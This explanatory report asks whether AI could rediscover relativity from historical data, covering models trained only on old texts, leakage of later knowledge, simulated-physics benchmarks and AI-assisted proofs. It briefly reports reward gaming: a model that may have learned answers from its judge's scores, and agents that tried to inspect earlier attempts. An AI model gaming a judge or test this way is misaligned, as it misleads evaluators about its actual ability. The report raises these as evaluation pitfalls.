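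Another problem with Hassabis's version is that developers know the target. They could choose an architecture that favours geometric explanations, train the system heavily on Riemann's mathematics, or keep adjusting it until relativity comes out, all without adding any text from after 1911. Benrimoh and colleagues guard against this by reviewing the training procedure before they reveal the breakthrough, and they don't want developers to fine-tune the system for it. Secrecy offers limited protection, though, when so few theories are suitable and the test is named after Einstein. Including less famous discoveries would make it harder to prepare for a particular answer.

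A critical Substack essay, also called *The Einstein Test*, argues that even an honest pass would prove little. A lookup table containing general relativity would produce the same equations as a system that understood space-time, and the test couldn't distinguish between them. The lookup table is a poor example, because somebody would have to put the answer in, and the sealed data are there to prevent that. Benrimoh and colleagues also argue that if a machine came up with special relativity on its own, it would be hard to deny its creativity without also doubting what is special about human intelligence. For a forecast, whether the system understands the theory matters less than whether it can do the same thing again.

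The essay's stronger point is that testers would recognise general relativity at once because they already know it, whereas the real task is to make a discovery that nobody can check against a known answer.

### What a pass or a fail would show

Jeannot describes the objection that language models can only recombine what they have read, while relativity required abandoning existing concepts. A pass without leakage would refute this objection by showing that a system can replace a field's basic concepts when the evidence is sufficient. In another interview, Hassabis made the modest and reasonable claim that such a system could then work on string theory or dark matter, and that its ideas would be worth investigating.

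A system that rediscovers relativity might still fail to find the next theory, because today's evidence may not be enough. If there is a 30% chance that the evidence is enough, even a system that always succeeds when success is possible has at most a 30% chance of finding the theory without new data. Shalyt and colleagues point out that if a system kept passing historical tests but made no comparable advance on current problems, that would suggest that part of the obstacle lies in physics and that better AI might not help much.

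A failure would usually be less informative than a pass. The system might lack the ability, but it might also have had too little text, too little time or a badly chosen question. To narrow down the cause, testers could give the same system ordinary problems that physicists solved between 1911 and 1915 without new concepts. If it failed those as well, the limited collection of old texts would be a likely cause. If it solved them, testers could give it Einstein's seven requirements and ask for the field equations, a step that Zahavy considers plausibly within reach of current models. A system that could derive the equations but couldn't find the requirements itself could do the mathematics of a new theory but would still need a person to choose its concepts.

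## What have models trained only on old texts managed to rediscover?

Models trained only on old texts have rediscovered very little so far. Several teams have built historical language models, trained from scratch only on texts from before a chosen date, but none has rediscovered relativity or quantum mechanics. The most interesting results are one answer that resembles Einstein's idea of light quanta, and some very short computer programs from a model whose training texts are mostly older than the digital computer. These models' failures are weak evidence about what a strong AI system could do, because the models are tiny by current standards and some do no better than guessing on hard school science questions.

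### Why testers can't just use a modern model

Telling a current model to pretend that the year is 1911 would be much easier than training one only on old texts, but it doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only causally related to the question (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026, *Time Machine Experiments*).

Suppose someone asks a modern model to explain Mercury's orbit as a physicist would have in 1911. The model can easily avoid the words "general relativity", but if it recommends studying the geometry of curved spaces, nobody can tell whether it worked this out or drew on a century of textbooks. If it proposes a hidden planet instead, it may only be playing the role well, so that answer wouldn't show what the model could have discovered either.

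Extra training on old books doesn't remove the later knowledge already in a model. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) cites research arguing that neither prompting nor fine-tuning removes anachronism. Testers therefore have to train a model from scratch and control all of its training data.

### Machina Mirabilis

Michael Hla has come closest to running the Einstein test. He wanted his model, Machina Mirabilis, to arrive at quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity using only texts from before 1900. The underlying network, GPT-1900, has 3.29 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns during training. According to the model card, Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, Hla trained it in four stages:

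1. The model learned to predict the next token in about 22 billion tokens of general text from before 1900.
2. It continued this training on physics texts. In one branch of the project, it went through a collection of pre-1900 physics five times, according to Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*.
3. Hla fine-tuned it on examples about physics so that it would respond to questions.
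4. He then used reinforcement learning. The model wrote answers, a modern language model judged them, and training made the kinds of answers that scored well more likely.

The questions in the last stage describe observations that nineteenth-century physics can't explain, including black-body radiation (which led to Planck's formula), the photoelectric effect and radioactive decay, and the model has to work out why the old physics fails. 张 reports that, for general relativity, Hla gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a closed elevator.

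When Hla asked about the photoelectric effect, the model once suggested that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses. This is close to Einstein's light quanta. But Newton had already thought that light consisted of particles, and nineteenth-century authors often discussed his view, so the model could have got much of this from its reading. The answer also lacks the part that made Einstein's idea a useful theory. Einstein gave each quantum of light of frequency f an energy hf, so an electron that needs energy A to escape from a metal leaves with at most

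E = hf − A

"Independent pulses" predicts nothing so specific.

Most of the model's other answers failed. 张 describes them as plausible-sounding physics that mostly imitated the wording of historical texts and showed no real understanding of how the phenomena were related.

According to the model card, this version has a physics score of 0.58, and a later version, v11, performed best. The card doesn't explain what the score means, so it is mainly useful for comparing versions. The score is also somewhat inflated, because Hla saved the model at the training step where its evaluation score peaked. A page of his drafts on Hugging Face lists about a dozen other reinforcement-learning runs, most dated February or March 2026. AI developers normally try many versions, but here Hla knew which discoveries he was aiming for, and the judge had that information too.

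If a judge scores answers against the correct one, a model can learn the correct answer from the scores. For example, if answers that mention separate portions of energy keep scoring high, the model may learn to mention them whatever the question is. It would then have learned part of quantum theory from its rewards, even if its training data contained no later text. Hla has suggested that the model may have been gaming the judge. He also worries that it was imitating its sources and that his prompts already posed the right question.

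The worry about the prompts is most serious for general relativity. The elevator thought experiment contains most of the equivalence principle, and even a model that answered perfectly would still have needed curved space-time and the field equations to reach the full theory. The photoelectric prompt is fairer because it had to supply the decisive measurements, which date from 1902, after the model's cut-off. But the model didn't have to pick this result out from hundreds of others.

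Hla also trained a related model on about 40 billion tokens from before 1905. Its model card, Hugging Face's *GPT-1905*, describes its knowledge as including Planck's early work and Lorentz's electron theory but not special relativity. It therefore has more relevant physics to draw on than the other model, which leaves less for it to discover.

### talkie and a test with computer code

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford's model, talkie, is much larger, with 13 billion parameters. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose this cut-off because works from before then are out of copyright in the United States. The training data include relativity and quantum mechanics, so talkie can't be used to test whether a model could rediscover either theory. Levine and colleagues suggest testing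 it on later ideas, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers or the patent for xerography, the process behind the photocopier, but they have not yet reported results.

They did test whether talkie could learn to program. They showed it and several smaller models a few functions in Python, a modern programming language, then asked for new ones and counted how many problems each model solved at least once in 100 attempts. The historical models did much worse than models trained on the web, which contains a lot of code, but they improved slowly as they got larger.

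The models' correct programs were all either one line long or small changes to an example. In the best case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and had to write the decoder. It copied the function and changed one plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. Perhaps it does, but the step is very small. The test is still useful because it measures how well a model handles an unfamiliar subject and can show progress long before any model finds a new theory.

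Levine and colleagues also built a "modern twin", a model with the same design and amount of training computation, but trained on text from the web. The twin did better on standard tests. When the researchers removed questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930, the gap shrank by about half, and the two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and work with numbers. Hla's experiment didn't include a modern twin of GPT-1900. If such a twin couldn't handle ordinary physics problems either, GPT-1900's failures would more likely be due to its size than to its training on old texts.

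### Measuring surprise

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so researchers can measure how unexpected it finds a piece of text. They add up the surprise of all the tokens and divide by the length of the text in bytes (in English, one byte is usually one character):

bits per byte = −(sum of log₂ p) / (number of bytes)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If the model has learned nothing from after its cut-off date, p should be lower for text about later events.

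Levine and colleagues tried this with nearly 5,000 descriptions of historical events from The New York Times. talkie's surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This may mean that the model can partly predict the 1930s and 1940s from what came before. But talkie also had some information about those two decades that it should not have had, and later text leaking into its training data would lower its surprise in the same way.

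Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) compared several historical models in *A Language Model from 1913*. Their own model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. They collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines and measured each model's "surprise", or how improbable it rated each event. They also questioned the models on 1,744 of these events, and counted an answer as correct only if it gave the right year and an accurate detail not in the question. The table also gives the models' scores on the harder part of ARC, a multiple-choice test of school science on which guessing scores about 25%.

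| Model | Cut-off | Parameters | Bits per byte, earlier events | Bits per byte, later events | Ratio | Earlier events recalled | Hard ARC questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 1.65 | 1.96 | 1.19 | 0% | 22.0% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.34 billion | 1.67 | 2.25 | 1.35 | 0.2% | 22.9% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 1.46 | 2.04 | 1.40 | 5.6% | 23.9% |
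| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 1.24 | 1.60 | 1.30 | 6.2% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 1.14 | 1.61 | 1.41 | 34.5% | 35.6% |

Where a model has several versions, the recall figures are for the best conversational version and the other figures are for the basic one.

Surprise is higher for later events in all five models. For TypewriterLM, the difference is about 0.37 bits per byte, or 37 bits over a 100-character description, so the model gives a typical later event a probability about a hundred billion times smaller. Llama 3.1, a modern model, showed no such rise when Luo and colleagues plotted its surprise by decade. Its ratio is also 1.42, but only 38 of the events happened after its 2023 cut-off, so that figure means little.

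The ratios don't show which model has the cleanest data, because a low ratio can result from later text in the training data or from poor knowledge of the earlier period. TimeCapsuleLLM has the lowest ratio, but its measured surprise is almost as high for earlier events as for later ones, and it recalled none of the earlier events correctly.

### How later knowledge gets in

Luo and colleagues also tested for leakage directly by asking the models about events after their cut-offs. The best-informed version of TypewriterLM gave some correct detail for 0.6% of these events, or about seven. By the same lenient standard, it got only 20% of earlier events right, although most of those were presumably in its training data. If it recalls leaked events equally well, then about 3% of the later events had leaked (0.6% divided by 20%). The true share could be higher, because a leaked event probably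 appears in fewer documents and so the model would recall it less often, or lower, if some of the seven answers were lucky guesses.

Some leaks come from wrong dates. TypewriterLM could give the year Czechoslovakia was founded, 1918, and an earlier version could describe the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced these answers to serial publications. The library catalogue sometimes dates a whole series by its first volume, so a volume of the Journal of the House of Representatives that describes the 1960s is dated 1789.

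Old texts can also contain newer additions, such as an editor's introduction or footnotes. These are especially hard to remove if the editor wrote in an old-fashioned style. Liu had this problem with a classical Chinese model whose training texts were supposed to stop at 1840. Most of the books had no dates, so Liu first dated each one by the earliest dynasty name in its opening lines. This method placed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. After thoroughly repairing the dataset, Liu searched for signs of later text that the cleaning rules did not cover, and still found four whole books that were probably from after 1840 and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

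talkie has similar leaks, although Levine and colleagues had filtered its training data with a program that looks for anachronistic phrases. When someone asked who was president of the United States in 1936, the model named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed several of his New Deal laws. It also knew about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

A model can pick up later knowledge even if the old texts it was trained on contain none. A newly trained model only continues text, so developers have to teach it to answer questions, and the easiest way is to use a modern model. Levine and colleagues took their first examples from sources such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had Anthropic's Claude judge talkie's answers, and finished with practice conversations between Claude and talkie. After this training, a smaller version of talkie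 answered in the numbered lists typical of modern web articles. According to Luo and colleagues, GPT-1900's conversational version learned from answers that modern models had written freely. This is riskier for a physics test because modern models could include ideas from relativity in those answers.

Luo and colleagues found a stricter method, in which every answer in TypewriterLM's training examples may use only words from a particular historical passage, plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". This restriction reduced the quality of the model's answers only slightly. In a comparison on 376 general requests, a judge preferred TypewriterLM's answers to GPT-1900's 46.5% of the time. But the method can't exclude every modern influence, because a modern model still helped to choose the examples and write some of the questions.

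None of these checks is good enough for an Einstein test. Liu's model passed a surprise test, with surprise rising clearly for events after 1840, but the test did not detect the late material that Liu had found by searching the texts. The test measures the bulk of the training data, while a single popular article about curved space-time could be enough to spoil a test of general relativity. Testers would do better to search the training data for specific later terms and names, leaving some of these out of the filtering rules to check whether the rules worked. This search could still miss a paraphrase that uses none of the expected words.

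### Badly scanned books

Nobody published digitally in 1930, so all of this text comes from scans that software has converted into characters. Older conversion software makes many mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, a model trained on its raw output achieved only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic corrections raised this to about 70%. Newer AI-based software is more accurate but sometimes inserts modern facts into old pages, so using it can increase leakage.

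Physics texts are probably harder to scan accurately than most, because the older software handles only the simplest page layouts well, and equations complicate the layout. Cleaning the text can make this worse. Luo and colleagues discarded fragments with a high proportion of symbols and, from their largest source, paragraphs of fewer than 100 characters. These filters are sensible for removing scanning errors, but they would also remove many equations, so a model could be trained on a physicist's explanation of a theory without the mathematics.

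Another problem is that TypewriterLM and talkie were trained almost entirely on English text, while Einstein published his main papers of 1905 to 1911 in German. Scientific papers from the Royal Society in London make up 0.13% of TypewriterLM's training text, and nearly all the rest is library books. The training text stops at 1913, close to the cut-off Hassabis proposed, but it lacks most of what a physicist in Zurich or Berlin would have read by then.

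### How far behind these models are

Before its physics training, the basic GPT-1900 model scored 23.9% on the harder ARC questions, which is no better than guessing. That is a very low starting point for a system that is supposed to find general relativity. The finished model can process only 2,048 tokens at once, or roughly 1,500 words for the question, reasoning and answer together, which is far too little for a long derivation.

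talkie, the strongest of the historical models in Luo and colleagues' comparison, scored 49.8% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019 with about an eighth as many parameters, scored 48.8%, and the small modern model Qwen3-4B scored 65.9%. Part of the gap comes from the test's modern English. When Luo and colleagues rewrote suitable questions in the style of around 1800, GPT-1900's score rose from 32% to 36% and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%. But Qwen3-4B was still slightly ahead of talkie, with less than a third of its parameters.

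The difference in computing power is even larger. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the first stage of GPT-1900's training took about 4 × 10²⁰ operations and talkie's training took about 2 × 10²². OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so it took about 3 × 10²³ operations, some 700 times as many as GPT-1900's first stage. GPT-3 was far weaker than the systems that solved famous mathematical problems in 2026.

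Hla's negative result should change people's minds very little. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that language models can in principle produce a framework-level theory, and that if they can, a model as small as GPT-1900 would have a 1% chance of showing it. After the model fails, the 50% should fall only to about 49.7%. A success would have been much more informative, provided that no later text had leaked into the training data.

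Larger historical models would make better tests. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues planned to release one at the level of GPT-3 that summer, but in September Yakura and colleagues still described talkie as one of the largest. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained on Polish texts from before 1918. It also describes Ranke-4B, a family of models with 4 billion parameters and cut-offs from 1913 to 1946. Constantin's *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (2026) describes building a small model with a 1900 cut-off as a hobby, for about $80.

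The supply of old text will limit how capable these models can become. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. A cut-off of 1911, the right one for general relativity, would leave less. Unless developers find ways for models to learn much more from each page, a model with that cut-off will remain years behind the AI systems whose abilities the test is supposed to measure.

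## Can AI find the laws of an artificial world?

Testers can get around the shortage of old texts by inventing the physics. They write a simulation that follows hidden laws, let an AI system watch it or experiment in it, and compare the system's theory with those laws. AI systems have found many simple laws this way. But in one prominent experiment, a model learned to predict planetary orbits almost perfectly without learning Newton's law of gravity.

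### Advantages and costs

No book contains the laws of an invented world, so testers can use the strongest current models instead of small ones trained only on historical text. They can also run as many trials as their budget allows, which makes it easier to rule out luck. They can adjust the difficulty one step at a time, for example by adding noise or hiding a planet, to see which change makes the system fail.

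Some leakage remains, as ARIA found when some agents tried to inspect earlier attempts. Language models have also learned a lot of real physics, so an invented law is easier to guess if it resembles a textbook one.

The main drawback of an artificial world is that its designer makes decisions that physicists had to make for themselves. A simulation usually reports positions, masses and times, so the system never has to work out whether these are the right quantities. Einstein reached special relativity by questioning what it means for two distant events to happen at the same time. The designer also knows that a simple law exists, whereas astronomers studying Mercury's orbit didn't know whether they needed a new theory or another planet to explain it.

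Nearly all early programs for finding laws worked with variables that people had chosen. In the late 1970s, BACON, an early form of symbolic regression, searched tables of measurements for combinations that stay constant, and rediscovered Kepler's third law. In 2009, researchers at Cornell University gave a program data from a swinging pendulum, and it found laws including Newton's second law of motion, according to Science Focus. An "AI physicist" built at MIT in 2018 worked out the laws of several simulated worlds from the motion of a bouncing ball. In 2020, AI Feynman recovered equations that appear in Richard Feynman's physics lectures, according to Shalyt and colleagues.

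### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Kepler described the shapes of planetary orbits, and Newton later explained them with a force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network that can predict orbits has also learned the force behind them.

They simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and turned the positions at regular intervals into sequences of tokens. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next token, as a language model does with text. It was very accurate, even for systems it had not seen. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of simply predicting that each planet stays where it was.

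Accurate predictions don't show whether the model learned Newton's law, because Kepler's ellipses would give them too. So Vafa and colleagues gave the model a new task, which was to predict the force between a star and a planet:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. A model that already represented masses and distances should be able to learn this from a modest number of examples. They read the model's force law out in four steps:

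1. They trained the model further on the correct strength of the force in about 9,000 systems with one star and one planet.
2. They had it predict the force in 1,000 other systems, after showing it only two correct values from each.
3. They gave these predictions, along with the true masses and distances, to a symbolic regression program, which searched for a formula that reproduced the predictions.
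4. They repeated the search on five random samples of the predictions, which they called galaxies.

The formula search found five different formulas, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. Another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). To check that the method worked, Vafa and colleagues applied it to a simple program that received the true masses, positions and velocities. This time the formula search found Newton's law in all five samples.

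张 dates this work to July 2026 and reports that the model produced a different law for each planetary system. This matches the 2025 paper, in which the formulas differ between samples drawn from many systems.

It is safer to conclude from the five formulas that the model had no single simple law of gravity than that it contained five laws. All five describe the predictions of the same model, and if those predictions follow no simple pattern, a formula search may return a different expression for each sample. Vafa and colleagues write only that the model extrapolates as if it constructs different laws.

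The model could hardly infer a planet's mass from its motion, because a planet's orbit barely depends on its own mass and the simulation left out the pull between planets. One might therefore also object that the task was unfair, but two other tests largely answer this objection. In the first, Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces on each planet in our solar system so that the largest equalled one, which removes the planet's mass from the problem. The model's predictions were still poor after it had seen 1% of the true forces. In the second, they trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, both of which visibly move. The formula search then gave F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is also wrong.

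Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest an explanation. Models that had learned to predict legal moves often reconstructed the board incorrectly, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The models had learned little more about the board than they needed to predict the next move. A model trained on orbits may likewise learn whatever predicts the next position, which doesn't have to include a force.

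Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models, including OpenAI's o3. They gave each model a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without saying that the values were forces, and asked for the remaining values. Most of the answers were poor. Those models are now well over a year old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

### Building in the right assumptions

Transformers can learn Newton's mechanics if they start with suitable assumptions. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a reply to Vafa and colleagues, points out that their model divided space into small cells and, before training, treated neighbouring cells as unrelated. The researchers instead built in the general assumptions that space is smooth, motion is continuous, and the next position depends mainly on the recent past.

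The last assumption matters because Newton's laws work from moment to moment. If x is a planet's position and a is its acceleration, then over a short time Δt

x(t + Δt) ≈ 2x(t) − x(t − Δt) + a(t) Δt²

A model given only the last few positions therefore has to compute something like the acceleration, which depends on the force. A model given a long stretch of the orbit can fit an ellipse to it instead. In the reply's experiments, short histories led to a Newtonian model and long ones to a Keplerian model.

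This is good evidence that the original failure came from the training set-up rather than a basic limit of transformers. It is weaker evidence that such a model could find an unknown theory, because the people who chose the assumptions knew which law they wanted. Continuous motion is a good assumption for planets, but it would have been a bad one for the electron in Bohr's atom, which jumps between orbits.

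Other researchers give their models even more of the theory. The models in *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) learn to predict force, energy and angular momentum as well as positions, so they receive Newton's concepts directly. Vafa and colleagues cite an earlier network that recovered the law of gravity from orbits, but its designers had already built in Newton's laws of motion.

In *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning*, Li, Gu and Wu (2024) trained a network to find its own variables. In one example, they gave it simulated weekly directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth over Copernicus's lifetime. The network had to compress these directions into a few internal numbers, learn an equation for how the numbers change, and reconstruct the observations. Two numbers were enough. Each was a combination of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from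 the Sun, and changed at a constant rate.

That is a small version of the change from an Earth-centred to a Sun-centred description, and nobody had asked the network to make it. But the simulated planets moved in perfect circles at constant speed, which made the Sun-centred description unusually simple. Li and colleagues could also recognise the two numbers because they knew which angles to compare them with. If a network produced two useful numbers for an unknown theory, somebody would still have to work out what they meant.

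### Experimenting on altered laws

Language models can also run their own experiments. NewtonBench, a benchmark by Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2026), contains 324 tasks across 12 areas of physics. Its designers changed known laws while keeping the units consistent, according to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026). For example, gravity might weaken with a different power of distance. The language model chooses the inputs for each experiment, gets the result, and has to write down the hidden equation.

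Each area has three altered laws, three levels of equation difficulty and three kinds of system. In the easiest kind, the model can measure the hidden law in isolation. In the other two, the law is part of a simple or complex system whose other equations the model knows, so it has to infer the law from the behaviour of the whole system.

Zheng and colleagues found that leading models could discover some of the laws, but their success fell steeply as the systems became more complex. Noise in the measurements also made them much less successful. The stronger models sometimes did worse when they could run computer code, because they settled on a formula that fitted reasonably well and stopped exploring too early. The models were from 2025, and current ones probably do better.

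*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) uses two scores for NewtonBench. A language model judges whether the proposed law is mathematically equivalent to the hidden one, ignoring the values of constants, and a program measures how well the law predicts the results for 5,000 inputs. The distinction matters for theories like general relativity. Newton's theory would score almost perfectly on prediction alone, because its error in Mercury's orbit is less than one part in ten million of the angle the planet travels.

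A model could get a perfect score on NewtonBench and still be far from producing a framework-level theory. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) notes that the relevant variables for each task are already known. The model has to find a new equation relating them, which is more like finding Planck's first radiation formula than producing his later derivation of it, and even less like developing quantum mechanics.

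Matt Wiemann and colleagues use stranger worlds in *DiscoverPhysics* (2026). One has two dimensions of space, and gravity weakens with distance r as 1/r instead of 1/r². It also has an "ether" that accelerates everything northwards. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 16 rounds of experiments. It found the 1/r law and correctly explained that the lines of force spread out over a circle instead of a sphere. But it missed the northward push, and a judge gave its explanation 4 out of 10.

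A single run can't show how good the model is in general. In this one, Claude found only the part of the law that follows from applying textbook physics to two dimensions. The push it missed is also easy to overlook, because accelerating every body equally doesn't change how freely moving bodies move relative to one another. Einstein's elevator thought experiment depends on the same fact.

*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) describes a test that gives the system less guidance. Its basic version has 15 simulated scenes. The first follows ordinary physics and contains three movable balls and a decorative tile that doesn't affect their motion. Each of the other 14 changes one physical law. The ordinary scene is a useful control because a system that reports a strange new law there would probably also invent laws where real physics needs none.

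### Disguising known discoveries

In AInstein, Mishra and colleagues strip real discoveries of their terminology and restate them as puzzles. These puzzles have an advantage over an invented world because scientists actually faced the problems and the solutions proved important.

But a model may still recognise the discovery behind a puzzle. Testers could ask it to name the discovery and discard the puzzles it recognises, though a model may use something from its training data without being able to name the source. Altering the law reduces this risk, because a model that gives the textbook version gets the wrong answer.

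The puzzle's writer also gives the model hints by choosing which facts to include while already knowing the answer. A model could do well on such puzzles and still be unable to pick out the important facts from the physics literature.

### Would success carry over to unknown physics?

Keyon Vafa hopes that worlds with known laws can serve as a test bed. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, he explains that if a model does well where researchers know the truth, they can have more confidence in it where they don't. How much more confidence they should have depends on the test. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a system can build framework-level theories, and that a system with this ability would pass 95% of the time. If a system without the ability would pass 80% of the time, because the test only asks for an altered formula, a pass raises the 50% to 54%. If a system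 without the ability would pass only 10% of the time, a pass raises it to 90%.

It is difficult to design a test of the harder kind. Science Focus suggests simulating a world in which an object's mass appears to increase with its speed, and thinks an AI might then find E = mc². That might well work, but the data would do much of Einstein's job. The system could fit the curve

m = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²)

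where m₀ is the mass at rest, without ever questioning whether time is the same for everyone. A better test would provide mostly slow-moving objects, a few puzzling results about light, and no hint that clocks are involved.

Shalyt and colleagues apply their argument about historical tests to artificial worlds too. If AI systems succeeded there but made no comparable advance in real physics, they argue, part of the obstacle might lie in physics itself. This is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to today's benchmarks, whose formula tasks don't require a system to choose new concepts. A system could find the altered formulas and still fail to solve quantum gravity because it lacks that ability.

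The gap would be relevant to physics only if the artificial worlds were hard in the same ways as the real one. The simulation shouldn't report the right variables, experiments should be limited and noisy, and some worlds should have no simple law. Once a system succeeded in such worlds, testers could remove data step by step until it failed. This would give a rough estimate of how much evidence it takes to find a new framework, which nobody can measure from the few historical cases. The estimate would be rough because people can only build a simulation around a framework they have already thought of, and the next theory of physics may depend on concepts that nobody has yet.

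## Is a conceptual leap beyond what AI now does?

By December 2026, AI systems could do almost any well-posed calculation in theoretical physics, and one had helped to prove the most famous open conjecture in mathematics. None had replaced the basic concepts of a field. Some researchers think that doing so requires an ability that language models lack. They have identified real weaknesses but haven't shown that the limit is permanent. The research record isn't enough to settle the question either, because people nearly always chose the problem and the concepts used to state it.

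### Calculations with a known method

AI's clearest successes in physics are on problems that experts already know how to solve. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in areas from fluid flow to cosmology. A world expert working without AI would typically need about a day or less to solve one. Many contributors took a calculation from one of their own recent papers and changed it enough that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one.

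One problem, for example, starts from a published calculation about black holes in five-dimensional space-time and asks for the result in four dimensions. An AI agent had to find the paper, adapt its equations, solve them numerically and report a single number. The same task took one of the paper's authors about a day.

GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of $2.33, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Without web search, each solved 46, so they seem to have memorised much of the physics literature. Chandra and colleagues initially marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, then checked and found that the errors were in the experts' solutions.

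Unlike the others, the one problem that Astra missed gave a curve and asked for a differential equation that would produce it, which is closer to proposing a law than to applying one. No other model solved it either. But the intended solution depends partly on a play on the question's wording, and a single problem is very little evidence of a general weakness.

Chandra and colleagues point out that calculation comes late in research, after physicists have constructed a theory, asked high-level questions about it, and turned those questions into something they can calculate. In their experience, agents are poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the first one proves too hard. When asked for new problems, agents tend to dwell on details that physicists find dull. Chandra and colleagues say they can't quantify these impressions. Another benchmark, *PHYRD* (2026),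 goes slightly further, with 43 problems that change the theoretical conditions of published work, but people still decide what to change.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, AI systems have solved problems for which nobody knew a method. Many of these results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language and proof checker that dates from 2013. A mathematician or an AI system writes the definitions, the statement and the proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows. A very short example is

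`theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b`

The part before `:=` is the claim that adding two whole numbers in either order gives the same result. The part after it is the proof, which here is just a reference to an earlier theorem. If someone changed the claim to `a + b = a`, the kernel would reject the proof.

Because the kernel accepts or rejects each proof, nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. But mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026). For example, Lean's mathematical library sets 1/0 equal to 0, so a carelessly written theorem about fractions can be valid in Lean but mean something its author didn't intend. Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten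 open problems of Paul Erdős, when the model had found existing solutions in the literature.

OpenAI's later result on an Erdős problem was new. The problem is to find how many pairs of points, among n points in a plane, can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that this maximum grows only slightly faster than n, meaning that for any ε above zero it stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved this with a family of arrangements that exceed the limit for some fixed ε. Jeannot writes that the disproof used tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply to the problem.

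The Riemann hypothesis concerns the prime numbers. If π(x) is the number of primes up to x and li(x) is a standard estimate of it, the hypothesis implies that for all but small x

|π(x) − li(x)| < √x ln x / 8π

There are about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion, and the estimate can be wrong by at most about 1.1 million. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean code with no conventional paper. By the next day, independent mathematicians had run several proof checkers on it and confirmed every step, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

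Alpöge says he started in a simpler area and steered the work towards another where he thought he could combine two ideas. Claude made a key suggestion near the end, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026). So a person supplied the question and much of the direction, and Claude supplied at least one essential idea and presumably most of the code.

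An earlier attempt on the hypothesis accidentally gave the AI more freedom. Anthropic recounts that Claude was asked to prove the hypothesis and failed, but produced a different new result about the zeta function, which is central to the problem. Claude also offered to write a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check the work. People had chosen the general subject but had not asked for that theorem.

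### Defining the Standard Model on a grid

The strongest AI-assisted result in fundamental physics so far concerns the definition of an existing theory. Physicists usually calculate with the Standard Model by starting from particles that don't interact and adding corrections. This works very well for many purposes but doesn't fully define the theory. One way to define it is to replace continuous space-time with a grid, or lattice, do the mathematics there, and then make the grid finer.

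The obstacle is that a grid creates extra particles. Replacing derivatives with differences between neighbouring points turns a particle's momentum p into

sin(ap) / a

where a is the grid spacing. This is almost equal to p when p is small, but it is also zero at p = π/a, where the grid therefore holds a second, unwanted particle. The same thing happens in each of the four dimensions, so one particle becomes 2⁴, or 16.

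Physicists can remove the 15 extra particles by making them very heavy, but the simplest way mixes left-handed and right-handed particles. The weak nuclear force treats the two kinds differently, so this method doesn't work for it. A later method avoids the mixing but leaves a phase undetermined in the sum over all particle configurations. Martin Lüscher showed how to choose this phase consistently for forces like electromagnetism. The Standard Model also contains forces whose carriers act on one another, and the general problem remained open for these.

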